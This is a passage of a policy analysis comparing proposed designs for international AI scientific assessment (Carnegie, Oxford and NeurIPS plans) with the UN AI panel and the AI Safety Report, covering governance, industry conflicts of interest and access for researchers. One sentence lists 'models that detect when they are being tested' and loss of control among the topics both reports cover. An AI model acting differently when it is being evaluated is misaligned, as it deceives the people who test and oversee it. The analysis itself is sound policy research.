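A learned society has no formal standing with governments. Bommasani credits the IPCC's success partly to governments' involvement, but the NeurIPS pilots do not involve governments. Governments would not have asked the questions or nominated anyone, so they would have little reason to accept an unwelcome answer. The society's reputation might be enough to persuade them on a technical matter such as which tests are reliable, but probably not on whether a country's leading companies are safe.

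NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and people from industry help lead it. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can manage these conflicts of interest much as it does in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, whereas a large part of the field has a stake in which tests regulators require.

NeurIPS's standing with researchers is less secure than the proposal assumes. In March 2026 it announced a policy that effectively barred submissions from organisations under US sanctions, including the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC (The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). China's main science association stopped funding researchers to attend, and Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott. The organisers apologised and changed course, saying they had meant to apply only a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers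 and terrorist groups (The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*). The reversal took four days, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the damage lasted longer and that some Chinese scientists refused to help oversee peer review. A consensus process that lost China's researchers would have little claim to represent the field.

Other researchers cannot enter the host country. The Logic's *Researchers still waiting on visas* reports that an Oxford research fellow cancelled a trip to the 2018 NeurIPS conference in Montreal for lack of a visa. The 2026 conference offers more choice, with sites in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, but all three cities are in rich countries. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* notes that the host governments alone decide who may enter.

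Bommasani suggests that people who cannot travel take part through OpenReview, the website NeurIPS already uses for peer review. That would work well for surveys and written comments, but less well for a live debate, which people with unreliable internet connections might be unable to follow. Most participants would still be AI researchers, who may know which tests are sound but not how a benefits office uses an AI system.

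### One finding under each design

The table compares the designs by illustrating how each set of rules would treat the same real finding, that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models and governments mostly see the results developers choose to share. Companies might want to soften this finding, and so might the governments of the countries where they are based. The table is not a prediction, and it assumes that the slower UN report in the Carnegie plan would copy the IPCC's rules.

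| Design | Who could delete the finding | Who could record dissent | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie plan, UN report | Any one government, from the summary | Any government | Several years |
| Carnegie plan, independent report | The academics in charge | Not specified | A year or less |
| Oxford plan, working group report | The group's experts | Experts, in the text | About six months |
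| Oxford plan, annual report | The expert committee, or 27 of 40 governments | Any government on the council | About a year |
| NeurIPS working group and survey | The working group | Researchers, through the survey | Up to a year |
| UN AI panel, as created | The panel's members | No published procedure | Under four months in 2026 |

Under the Carnegie plan, the finding would appear first in the independent report. If a government later had it cut from the UN summary, readers could compare the two texts and see that it was missing, which readers of the IPCC's Berlin summary could not do. But that government could then present the weaker text as the one the world had agreed on.

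Under the Oxford plan, the finding would be most at risk in the working group. The groups would decide by consensus, so a single member with industry ties could hold out for milder wording. But Morse and colleagues also want the groups to include every credible position, which would let the other members print the finding alongside the objection. The group's report would be public before the council voted on the annual report, and the council could not change the group's report. A separate advisory council of companies could add a footnote to the annual report only if all its members agreed, and smaller firms that depend on the big developers' models might well refuse to agree.

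A NeurIPS survey would show how many researchers, many of whom work for the developers, believed the finding, but not whether it was true. A special-track paper that counted safety tests and recorded who designed them would be better evidence.

The Oxford plan handles this example best because it would publish the finding within months and show which governments objected, though its rules for amendments would still need fixing. The Carnegie plan's independent report would be similarly fast, but a government that disliked the finding would have no obvious place to explain why.

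### What reached the UN panel

The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted shares several features with the Oxford plan, including working groups, short reports on particular topics and an annual report timed for the Global Dialogue. But the March draft already contained versions of them all, so the resemblance is not evidence that Morse and colleagues influenced the negotiators.

The resolution has none of the features that set their plan apart: a council of governments, dissenting footnotes, fixed working groups, and advisory councils for companies and civil society. The closest thing to the council of governments was the plenary that negotiators dropped in June 2025.

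The UN panel also lacks the Oxford plan's limits on industry. Under that plan, people with industry ties could have held at most 12 of the 60 to 80 places in the working groups, and none on the committee that would have written the annual report. At least ten of the UN panel's 40 members work for, run or have founded businesses, and these members can all help write its annual report.

The UN panel has the broad scope proposed in the Carnegie plan, but not the slow cycle or the governments' role in shaping the text. It more closely resembles the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues considered and thought less suitable for AI. Governments give that committee data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions about economic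 benefits. They feared that a similar panel on AI would dilute the content on risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The first fear has not come true, since the UN panel's critics complain that it gives catastrophic risks too much attention.

The NeurIPS proposal came out after governments had adopted the resolution, but the UN panel could still use its survey method. The panel could poll its 40 members anonymously before and after they discussed a disputed finding, then publish the results. Governments would see how divided the panel was without any member having to dissent in public.

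### Whether the two reports complement each other

At least formally, the world now has roughly what the Carnegie paper proposed: a UN report and a separate report on advanced AI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) had already warned that the British-led report might overlap with work at the UN and the OECD.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the 2026 AI Safety Report complement each other to some extent, as Bengio and colleagues intended when they narrowed the Safety Report. The UN panel covers languages, children's rights and the gap in AI capacity between countries. It also uses the Safety Report as its source for the claim that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the idea of an "evidence dilemma". Findings published in February therefore reached a much larger group of governments in July, which is how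 Pouget and colleagues hoped the arrangement would work.

The two reports also overlap considerably. Both cover the growth of AI capabilities, models that detect when they are being tested, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The UN panel's first brief, on loss of control, could easily have been an update to the AI Safety Report. Like that report, the panel focuses mainly on general-purpose AI, so both give less attention to the narrower systems that governments use to detect fraud or assess loan applicants.

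The two reports also share people. Besides Bengio, four members of the UN panel contributed to the 2025 AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. So did Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts, which should help the teams avoid needless contradictions. But a minister who reads in both reports that developers control most safety testing might think two separate groups reached the same conclusion, when one was citing the other.

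The UN panel has so far been faster than the AI Safety Report, and governments cannot change its text. This weakens Pouget and colleagues' main reason for wanting a second report, which was that they expected the UN to be slow and open to political pressure. The best remaining reasons for keeping both are depth and backup. A team that spends a year on a few risks can examine the evidence more closely than a panel that covers everything from farming to elections. And if the General Assembly closes the UN panel in 2027, or Britain stops supporting the AI Safety Report, governments will still have the other.
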